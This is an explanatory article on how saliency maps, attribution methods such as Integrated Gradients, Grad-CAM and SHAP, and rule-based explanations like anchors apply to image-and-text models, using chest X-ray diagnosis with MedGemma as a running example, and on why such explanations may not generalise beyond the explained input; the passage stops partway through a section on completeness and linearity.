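# What Saliency Maps, Attributions and Similar Examples Can Show About Large Image-and-Text Models

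## How local explanations of image-and-text models work

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. For models that work with images, it is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, whose colours show how much influence on the output a method assigns to each part of the image. Other local explanations score the words of a question or show similar cases. Researchers developed most of these methods in the 2010s for image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. The methods have since been applied to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and either answer in text or score how well the two match.

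Suppose a doctor asks an image-and-text model whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The model answers yes, and a heat map highlights the heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) open *Attention Without Grounding*, an audit of medical models, with this case and remark that the map "feels reassuring". The map alone does not justify two conclusions that a viewer may be tempted to draw: that the model said yes because it found the heart and judged its size, and that it will do the same on the next thousand X-rays. The first conclusion depends on how well the map matches the computation behind the answer. The second also requires that computation to stay the same when the patient, the scanner and the hospital change.

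### From pixels to an answer

MedGemma 4B, a small open medical model, is a convenient example because many of the chest X-ray studies use it. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes it as a medical adaptation of Gemma 3, a general-purpose open model, and lists cardiomegaly among the conditions tested.

Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. An image encoder of about 400 million parameters then divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), mixing in information from the other patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors to form a 16 by 16 grid, and a linear projection brings these 256 vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. Each of the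 256 is an image token that stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so no map drawn on this grid can be finer than that.

The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and passes it through 34 layers. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, computes for each position a set of weights that sum to one, and uses them to average information from other positions. Words draw only on what stands before them. Image tokens in Gemma 3 draw on one another in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next piece of the answer. It picks one, appends it and repeats. With $v$ for the image tokens, $q$ for the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the answer, and extending the notation of *From Pixels to Prompts*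 (2026) to include the question:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v, q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A one-word "yes" depends on the image and the question, but the tenth word of a longer reply also depends on the nine before it. An attribution, which gives each part of the input a score, needs a single number to explain. For a yes/no question, that number can be the probability of "yes" or its lead over "no", but a paragraph of free text has no such obvious number. This is one reason studies of chest X-rays use yes/no questions. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed template to ask, for every finding, whether there is evidence of it in the image.

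Two details of this pipeline matter for any heat map. First, resizing images to a fixed size can make small objects disappear, as the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges. Gemma 3 addresses this by cutting large images into crops and encoding each one separately. Second, a token may not encode the part of the image that matches its place in the grid. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that training a model to predict the next word does not reward preserving what the image tokens originally encoded. Deep in the network, the vector at the heart's position may therefore encode something else.

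Newer models use different patch grids. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most models in that family use 16-pixel patches and have a configurable limit of between 70 and 1,120 image tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version has no image encoder and feeds 48-by-48-pixel patches into the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

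The oldest family uses derivatives. In a linear model the weight on a pixel states directly how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of one image $x_0$. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

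$$w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The method takes an image and a class, runs one backward pass through the network and returns a map at full pixel resolution. Pixels are bright where a small change would move the class's score a lot. The original network classified photographs into 1,000 categories. In today's much deeper language models, gradients fluctuate from layer to layer and the maps come out speckled. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reviews this problem.

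Besides being noisy, a gradient can be zero for a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function goes flat at $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the input gets no credit for the change.

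Their repair, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The baseline is a reference input meant to contain no signal; for images they recommend a black picture. Pixel $i$ receives

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The output is one signed score per pixel, and the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. On a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina, the method gave positive scores to the rims of lesions and negative scores to their interiors. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, whatever its role. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air appears dark.

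Grad-CAM gives up fine detail for a steadier picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which consists of many feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of where one learned feature occurs. They average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of a map to get its weight, then add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part:

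$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the classifiers used in the Grad-CAM paper, the map is a 14 by 14 grid. Software stretches this grid over the picture, which produces the soft blobs familiar from medical papers. Unlike several earlier methods, Grad-CAM gives different maps for different answers. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" covers the cat. Adaptations to vision-language models typically use the grid of image tokens in place of the feature maps.

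### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct approach is to remove part of the input and run the model again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Zeiler and Fergus, introduced occlusion, which covers a portion of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan apply this to MedGemma, filling one square of the model's own 16-by-16 grid with grey at a time. This takes 256 runs per X-ray and produces a map of how much hiding each square lowers the model's margin for its answer.

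Occlusion measures the effect of actually changing the input, which gradients and attention weights do not. But if two regions carry the same evidence, hiding either one alone may not change the score. The score can also fall simply because the network was never trained on images with a grey square on the chest. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against all tests of this kind.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many parts of an image at once. It applies hundreds or thousands of random masks, scores each masked copy, and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the maps for MedGemma were almost uniform because its answers barely changed under random masking.

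LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also uses altered copies but fits a small model to them. For an image, it groups pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels and replaces random subsets with the average of neighbouring pixels. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the original model's score from which superpixels are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original image and penalising complexity. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. This description comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which shows that LIME and five other methods all express an explanation as a base value plus a sum of scores, one for each feature present.

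Within that form, they proved, only one set of scores meets three conditions together. The scores must add up to the model's output; an absent feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever else is present, its score must not fall. The scores that qualify are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a joint payoff among players. For a feature $i$ in a set $F$:

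$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one by one.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The input is $(1, 3)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The output is 0 with neither feature present, $\min(1,0) = 0$ with only $x_1$, $\min(0,3) = 0$ with only $x_2$, and 1 with both. The output therefore rises only when the second feature is added, and that feature is credited with the whole increase. Each feature is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Integrated Gradients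 instead gives all the credit to $x_1$. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

The two methods measure different effects, although Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The even split reflects the fact that setting either number to zero eliminates the output. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 3.1 doesn't change the output, which is why the other method gives it zero. A viewer who sees only the finished heat map cannot tell which effect it shows.

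Computing exact Shapley values is also infeasible for images. With 256 image tokens, there are $2^{256}$ subsets, or about $10^{77}$. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP methods instead estimate the values, for instance by running a weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets. To represent a missing feature, they average the model's output over the values that feature might have taken.

### Reading attention weights, and asking the model

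Vision-language models already compute attention weights, so mapping them takes almost no extra computation. Sadanandan and Behzadan take the weights from the last word of the input to the 256 image tokens and average them over layers 10 to 20. The output is again a 16-by-16 map. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers to track information that passes through intermediate tokens. Shen notes that it also amplifies noise as networks get deeper.

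An attention weight measures how much information one position draws from another, but not whether or how later layers use that information. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection about the networks of 2017, where attention was one of several routes from input to output. Some newer methods therefore multiply each weight by its gradient and keep only the weights whose increase would favour the answer. Maps can also mislead because software rescales them for display, so some region always looks hottest, even when the answer hardly depends on the image.

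Xiong and colleagues count prompting as another family, in which the user asks the model which part of the image supports its answer. The reply is another output of the same model and does not necessarily describe how the model produced that answer.

Methods that use gradients or attention weights need access to the model's internals, while occlusion and RISE need only its scores. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) tested three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and left out proprietary frontier models because their interfaces do not reveal even the scores. Xiong and colleagues used six open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Most of what researchers know about heat maps for vision-language models therefore concerns systems much weaker than the best ones on the market.

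Example-based explanations show training examples instead of a map. For the X-ray with the enlarged heart, a system might show the five training images whose internal vectors are closest to the X-ray's, along with their diagnoses. Or it might show the training images that most influenced the answer. Influence functions estimate this influence by calculating how the output would change if one example had more or less weight in training. The viewer then judges the answer by comparing the X-ray with the images shown.

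### A convincing map and a correct one

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what determined the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Ky and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, warn that a method can score well on measures of plausibility by finding the conspicuous object, whether or not the model used it. The risk is greater in vision-language models because they can often answer from the question alone.

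A saliency map that highlights the heart is plausible because a doctor would look there. But if the model had learned that a certain label in the corner of the X-ray goes with sicker patients, a faithful map would highlight the corner. That map would look wrong but be far more useful to the hospital than the reassuring one.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness as early as 2016. Using occlusion as the reference, they checked whether Grad-CAM ranked the regions of an image in the same order across 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. That comparison is fair, but 0.254 is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They also expected a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, since a fully faithful explanation would have to describe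 the entire network.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which places in an image mattered, leaving out how the model used them. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged when it takes up more than about half the width of the chest, so the right reason for that answer is a ratio between two widths. A model that measured the ratio and a model that reacted to a bright patch in the middle of the film could produce much the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

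### One image and all the others

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole population of inputs, from local methods, which take a particular example as part of their input. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier produced both kinds. For each class, they generated an artificial picture that maximised the class's score, showing what the network had learned about, say, dogs in general. Each of their saliency maps was specific to one photograph.

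A local explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. If it shows that a model relied on the heart in one patient's X-ray, researchers have to make an assumption to conclude that the model will do the same for the next patient, usually that it handles similar-looking X-rays in a similar way. They can test such assumptions. They can also measure a general statement's coverage (the share of inputs to which it applies) and its precision (the share of those inputs on which it is true).

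How much this matters depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor checking a single answer only needs the map to be faithful for that image.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention the question of whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. A single image on which it demonstrably does so proves that the fault exists, but not how common it is. Selvaraju and colleagues investigated a fault more fully in a classifier of doctors and nurses, which they had trained on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on new test images, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the men and women in the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The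 heat maps had led them to suspect a gender bias, and the count and retraining allowed them to draw a conclusion about the model as a whole.

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires the most from an explanation. In another Grad-CAM experiment, 54 online workers saw explanations from two photo classifiers that had given the same correct label, and rated which classifier was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favoured the more accurate classifier by an average of 1.27 points with the sharper variant of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. So heat maps can help lay people pick the better of two models, at least on images that both get right. A hospital's decision is harder because it needs to know how often one model will be wrong on future patients, including those with rare conditions. A thousand good heat maps of ordinary hearts are evidence about the rare cases only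 if the model treats both alike.

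## How far an explanation reaches beyond its own input

People who have seen why a model answered yes on one X-ray tend to form expectations about the next one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, proposed judging explanations by those expectations. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, and precision is how often those predictions are right. They also count effort, the work of reading and applying an explanation.

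Gradients and linear explanations such as LIME fall short of this standard because they can be accurate close to the input but do not specify how far from it they stay accurate. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". That is correct for this sentence, but a user who applies the same weight to a sentence containing "not good" will make the wrong prediction.

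Their remedy is the anchor, a rule that is sufficient for the model's output. As long as its conditions hold, the output almost always stays the same, whatever else changes. For the review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". Let $A(z) = 1$ if an input $z$ meets all the conditions of rule $A$, let $x$ be the input to explain, and let $D$ be a distribution of inputs. Then

$$\text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[A(z)], \qquad \text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big)$$

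Suppose a hospital uses 10,000 old X-rays to test a proposed rule that its model answers yes to cardiomegaly whenever the film comes from a portable machine and shows a pacemaker. If 400 films meet both conditions and the model answers yes on 380 of those, the rule's coverage is 4% and its precision is 95%. Both figures depend on the pool of films. A hospital that takes more X-rays with portable machines would get a different coverage and perhaps a different precision.

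### How the search for an anchor works

The search treats the model as a black box and needs only its outputs. In the 2018 version it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Build candidates by adding one condition that the input $x$ meets.
3. For each candidate, generate altered inputs that satisfy its conditions, run the model on them, and record how often the output stays the same.
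4. Spend further runs where the ranking is still uncertain, by sampling from the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.
5. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each by another condition.

A candidate rule qualifies as an anchor once the lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The algorithm returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. It always finds one, because a rule that lists every feature of $x$ is perfectly precise, although that rule applies only to $x$.

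On three tabular datasets (income, re-arrest and loans) and three kinds of model, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7%. A simulated user who applied each LIME formula to all other inputs was right only 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But the anchors' greater reliability came with narrower scope, since the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test inputs.

Several anchors together cover more inputs than one. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a set greedily to cover as many inputs as possible. For one model that predicts re-arrest, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. In the 2016 paper, two rules covered 65% of the inputs in an income dataset and 81% in a dataset of hospital readmissions. The researchers note that these conditions favored their method, since the models behaved simply over much of the input space.

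Ten rules like the invented one would cover at most 40% of the X-rays, and less if some films fall under two rules. The remaining 6,000 or more films may not be a random sample, because a procedure that looks for large coverage picks common patterns first. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that predictions of very rare classes, and predictions close to the model's decision boundary, may need long, specific rules with little coverage. Unusual patients are therefore likely to be over-represented among the films that no rule describes. A rule can also fail for unusual patients it does cover. The 20 exceptions in the invented example might all be patients with the same rare heart defect, in which case a rule with 95% precision would be wrong for every one of them.

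### Anchors on images

On images, anchors use superpixels, as LIME does. These reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). Each condition in the rule requires one superpixel to look as it did in the original image. To test a candidate rule, the software keeps the superpixels in the rule and pastes a different image over the rest.

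Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Inception V3, a photo classifier. When an image contained the anchor for a zebra, the model predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, although the anchor included neither four legs nor a head. For a beagle, the model's confidence stayed above 90% on composites in which the dog was underwater or had a human body. These results show what the classifier can do without.

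Coverage, however, now means the share of composites made from this one photograph in which the chosen superpixels survive. If the software keeps each superpixel with a probability of one half, every anchor of three superpixels has a coverage of one in eight, whatever it depicts. The rule as written applies to no other photograph, because none contains exactly those pixels. To extend it, someone has to translate "these pixels" into "a beagle's face", and the statistical guarantee does not cover that translation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that explanations from such composites cannot be compared across images. With tabular data the two meanings are easy to separate, and *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) reports coverage of the real dataset and of artificial cases separately.

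Anchors also depend on the choice of superpixels. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) found that two standard algorithms follow the edges in an image too closely, and that one of them placed many of its regions on the background and on details such as a car's door handle. A faint shadow on an X-ray may not get its own region, in which case no anchor can single it out.

### Anchors on questions about an image

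Rules about words work better. Ribeiro and colleagues tested early visual question-answering systems by keeping the picture fixed and varying the question. In one case the anchor was the word "What", and about 95% of questions containing it got the answer "banana", including a question about what the ground was made of. Anyone can check whether a question contains the word, so it is clear which questions the rule covers, though it covers only questions about that picture.

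The 2018 paper also reports a study with 26 students, who predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing an explanation. The students could say "I don't know". The researchers limited the model to its five most common answers.

| Explanation shown | Picture 1: questions attempted | Picture 1: correct when attempted | Picture 2: questions attempted | Picture 2: correct when attempted |
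|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 30.8% | 68.4% |
| LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 76.3% |
| Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

LIME made the students much more willing to predict, but their predictions were slightly less accurate on the first picture. With anchors, they attempted fewer questions than with no explanation and were nearly always right. The study is small, with about 13 people for each combination of picture and explanation, but the differences in accuracy are large.

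### Rules about groups and rules about attributions

An anchor describes a model coarsely because it gives one output for everything it covers. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) argues for regional explanations, which describe how a model treats a sizeable group of similar inputs. VINE varies one feature of every case in a dataset, draws the resulting predictions as curves, clusters the curves and looks for a short condition that describes each cluster. In Britton's example of a bike-sharing service, warm weather raises the predicted number of riders at weekends but matters less on weekdays.

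More recent work on regional explanations includes *GRANITE* (2026), which divides the feature space into regions so that different attribution methods disagree less within each, and *ExplainReduce* (2025), which selects a small set of local models to stand in for many. *ExplainReduce* defines coverage as the share of cases that at least one of the selected models explains within a chosen error. These methods are difficult to apply to images because they need features with a stable meaning. "Temperature" is the same quantity in every row of a table, but pixel 5,000 may show a rib in one X-ray and the background in another. Britton leaves out images and text for this reason.

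Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, take a different object for their rules: the attributions themselves. Their starting point is a habit of reading. Someone sees that a sentiment model's word "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48 and concludes that strongly positive words push the model towards a positive answer. ExSum (short for "explanation summary") turns that impression into a rule with a condition, here that a word is more positive than "memorable", and a predicted range for the score, here 0.48 to 1. Three measures then apply:

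- Coverage is the share of all words that meet the condition.
- Validity is the share of those words whose score falls in the predicted range.
- Sharpness measures how narrow the range is. It is roughly the share of all scores in the data that fall outside it.

The rule about positive words covered 1.6% of words and was valid for only 3.1% of those. To reach about 90% validity, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which cut sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. At that width, the rule means little more than that positive words seldom count against a positive answer. The expectation that words like "the" and "of" hardly matter also did poorly, as more than a third of them scored outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

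More care improved the results only modestly. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules for the sentiment model, a version of the language model RoBERTa. Together the rules covered every word and had 89.4% validity on new sentences, but only 26.2% sharpness. Their ranges were so wide that they would contain a randomly chosen score about three times in four, so the rules add rather little. Simulated users who generalised from one, ten or thirty explanations mostly did worse. This is a reason to doubt a theory of the model based on a dozen heat maps.

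Zhou and colleagues tested only text models, and each set of rules took them about three hours to write. For chest X-rays, each patch would need a label, such as heart, lung or text marker, in place of a word's sentiment or part of speech. Researchers could then check how often the heart patches score highly when the model's answer is yes for cardiomegaly. Even a perfectly valid rule of this kind would describe only the attributions, unless they were faithful to the model.

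### Boxes in which an explanation holds

A user who wants to keep a linear explanation can instead measure how far it stays accurate. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) search for a large box around an input within which a simple model $g$ stays within a chosen error of the complex model $f$. The box sets lower and upper limits for each feature, so a user can easily check whether a new case lies inside. They require 99% confidence that the simple model is accurate on at least 99% of the box's volume.

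To support the guarantee, the algorithm draws random points from the box and rejects the box if any of them fails. If points failed in more than 1% of the box's volume, the chance that $n$ random points all pass would be below $0.99^n$, which falls under 1% at $n = 459$. Because the algorithm tests many boxes, it makes each further test stricter. It builds the box by starting with one feature at a time and merging the results.

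A small box can show that an explanation is misleading. The researchers compared two models, one that ignored a feature and one that used it, under linear explanations that gave the feature zero weight. The box was far shorter along that feature for the model that used it.

The datasets were small tables with 4 to 30 features, because the method scales poorly. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even approximating the largest box takes a number of model runs on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ for $D$ features. That is about 155 million runs for 30 features and $6 \times 10^{75}$ for the 256 image tokens of a model like MedGemma 4B. Their algorithm finds a good box rather than the best one, but it still needed about 245,000 runs per linear explanation on the 30-feature dataset. On artificial clusters of data, its boxes captured 82% of the surrounding cluster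 with two features and 53% with ten.

The guarantee is also measured by volume, which counts every point in the box as equally likely. Real X-rays make up a tiny share of all possible pixel patterns, so a box of images could pass the test even if the explanation failed on every real X-ray inside it.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) tries a similar idea on images. It looks for the largest cube around an input, with the same width for every feature, in which the explanation's error stays below 0.25. The algorithm widens the cube after each success and narrows it after each failure. The paper reports regions for five photographs from each of two image collections, using the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG11. LIME's regions were usually wider than SHAP's, because LIME's explanations tend to fit the explained input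 less exactly but stay accurate further from it. However, the paper used a credit dataset with 23 features, not images, to show that one explanation could serve for other cases, saving 80% of the queries to the model.

Their synthetic test suggests why images are harder. The model's output has a slope of 1 in each of $d$ features, while the explanation has a slope of 0.75. If every feature moves by $w$, the error is $0.25\,dw$, which stays within 0.25 only up to $w = 1/d$. With 10,000 features, the region extends 0.0001 in each direction. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, adjacent grey levels in an ordinary image file differ by about 0.004, so the region would contain no other image that such a file could store. Real networks differ from this toy function, but small errors can add up over thousands of pixels in the same way.

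A proof can sometimes replace the sampling. Suppose a linear explanation with weights $\alpha$ is exact at the input, and the model's output never changes faster than a known rate $L$. Then, as Dhurandhar and colleagues show, the error stays below a tolerance $\bar\theta$ for every input within a distance of

$$\frac{\bar\theta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + L}$$

The rate $L$ is often intractable to compute and hard to approximate, as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. Overestimating $L$ keeps the proof valid but shrinks the region it covers.

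### What learning theory adds

Boxes give an answer for one explained input at a time. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, ask whether local explanations that fit the data at hand will also fit unseen points nearby, on average. The usual measure is neighbourhood fidelity, which despite its name is an error, so lower is better. For an explanation $g_x$ computed at $x$ and a distribution $N_x$ of points around it,

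$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\big]$$

The neighbours $x'$ are typically random alterations, many of them unlike anything in the data. Li and colleagues therefore swap the roles. Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) takes a real input $x$ and measures how well explanations computed at nearby points $x'$ predict the model's output there:

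$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

They then prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{MNF}_{\text{unseen}} \;\le\; \text{MNF}_{\text{fitted}} + O\big(\rho\,\mathcal{R}\,\ln m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of real inputs used to fit the explanations. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how easily the simple formulas can fit noise, and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap. With 10,000 inputs, and leaving out constants and the logarithm, the penalty is 0.01 with full overlap and 1 with none. Without overlap, more data does not help, because each explanation depends only on its own few points.

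The choice of width is therefore a trade-off, because wide neighbourhoods share data but a simple formula fits them less well. On several small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found intermediate widths at which $\rho$ grew only like $m^{0.2}$ while the fit stayed good. In most of their tests, the gap between fitted and unseen points also narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened.

The theorem concerns methods that fit all their explanations to one shared sample of real data. LIME can generate any number of artificial neighbours, so its problem is whether they are realistic. Li and colleagues warn that for images, the neighbourhoods chosen in practice hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. The bound also holds only on average over inputs, so the explanation for a particular patient can be useless even when the average error is low.

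### Thousands of patches and answers in free text

All these methods depend on a notion of nearness. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model that is accurate within a ball of radius $r$ under a distance $d$. There are reasonable ways to choose $r$ and $d$ for a table of ages and blood pressures, but the choice is harder for X-rays. Shifting an X-ray two pixels sideways changes most of the pixel values but not the diagnosis, while a small new nodule changes few pixels and may change the diagnosis.

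Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest measuring distance between a network's internal vectors instead, which would help with the shifted film. But if the network has failed to encode the nodule, the X-rays with and without it will count as neighbours, and the region will look safe even though the model cannot distinguish them.

Researchers also cannot expect to cover the whole input space with local explanations. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), the complexity needed for a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which is part of why local methods are attractive.

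Jin and colleagues get around the number of patches by asking a narrower question. They keep the features that an explanation marks as important, hide the rest, and then reveal up to $r$ more at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, a Vision Transformer (an image classifier that works on patches) recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the features LIME had selected, but switched to "coral reef" when three more became visible. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the method needs

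$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random trials. For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738, whether the image has a hundred patches or ten thousand. This is a real advance on methods whose cost explodes with dimension. But every trial is a masked version of the same photograph, and the result leaves open what the model does with a second turtle.

An explanation can apply to other photographs only if its conditions are things that photographs can share. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They locate each concept as a direction in the model's internal vectors, using CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match. They then erase concepts and check whether the predicted label changes. One kind of explanation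 is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when all others are erased. For one image of a ship, "harbour" alone was enough. The other kind is a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the label.

They summarise a whole behaviour, such as all correctly classified ships, by counting such sets over many images. In tests on CLIP and two older classifiers, a few short explanations accounted for a large majority of the images in a group and also applied to unseen images on which the model behaved the same way. Of the recent attempts, this comes closest to anchors that extend across images. Its conditions are still limited to concepts that somebody listed, so an unlisted hospital tag cannot appear in any explanation. Checking every combination of concepts would also take exponentially many runs. The researchers avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the model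 away from its original answer, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Images are also grouped by what the model did, so a user who wants to predict the output for a new image does not yet know which group it belongs to.

Precision is harder to define for free text than for labels, because it counts how often $f(z) = f(x)$, and it is unclear when two paragraphs should count as equal. Two radiology reports can describe the same enlarged heart in different words, and changing one word can reverse a finding. Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with this in machine translation by explaining one feature of the output at a time, such as whether a certain Portuguese word appeared, and left the full output to future work. A hospital could similarly record whether each generated report mentions an enlarged heart. Coverage and precision would then be well defined, provided that the check recognises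 every way of describing the condition. Each finding would need its own rules, and a rule about the heart would not reveal an invented fracture elsewhere in the report.

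## Why an attribution can mislead about nearby inputs

Most heat maps come with no indication of which inputs they apply to, but people use them to make predictions anyway. If a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray gets a score near zero, a viewer will probably conclude that the model would have given the same answer without the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues found an example of this inference in medical research. In 2021, Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the survival measure they studied.

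Bilodeau and colleagues proved that conclusions drawn from an attribution about nearby inputs can be as unreliable as guesses. Their theorems cover Integrated Gradients, SHAP and every other attribution method that is complete and linear.

### Completeness and linearity

Let $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ be the score that a method gives to feature $j$ of input $x$ under model $f$. The baseline $\mu$ can be a single input, as in Integrated Gradients, or a whole distribution, such as the training data. Completeness then requires the scores to sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output on the baseline:

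$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity concerns models without interactions between features, where the output is a sum of one function per feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method that satisfies linearity gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

Both properties sound harmless, but for models without interactions they determine every score. A one-feature model has only one score, so completeness fixes it, and linearity extends the result to each term of the sum:

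$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

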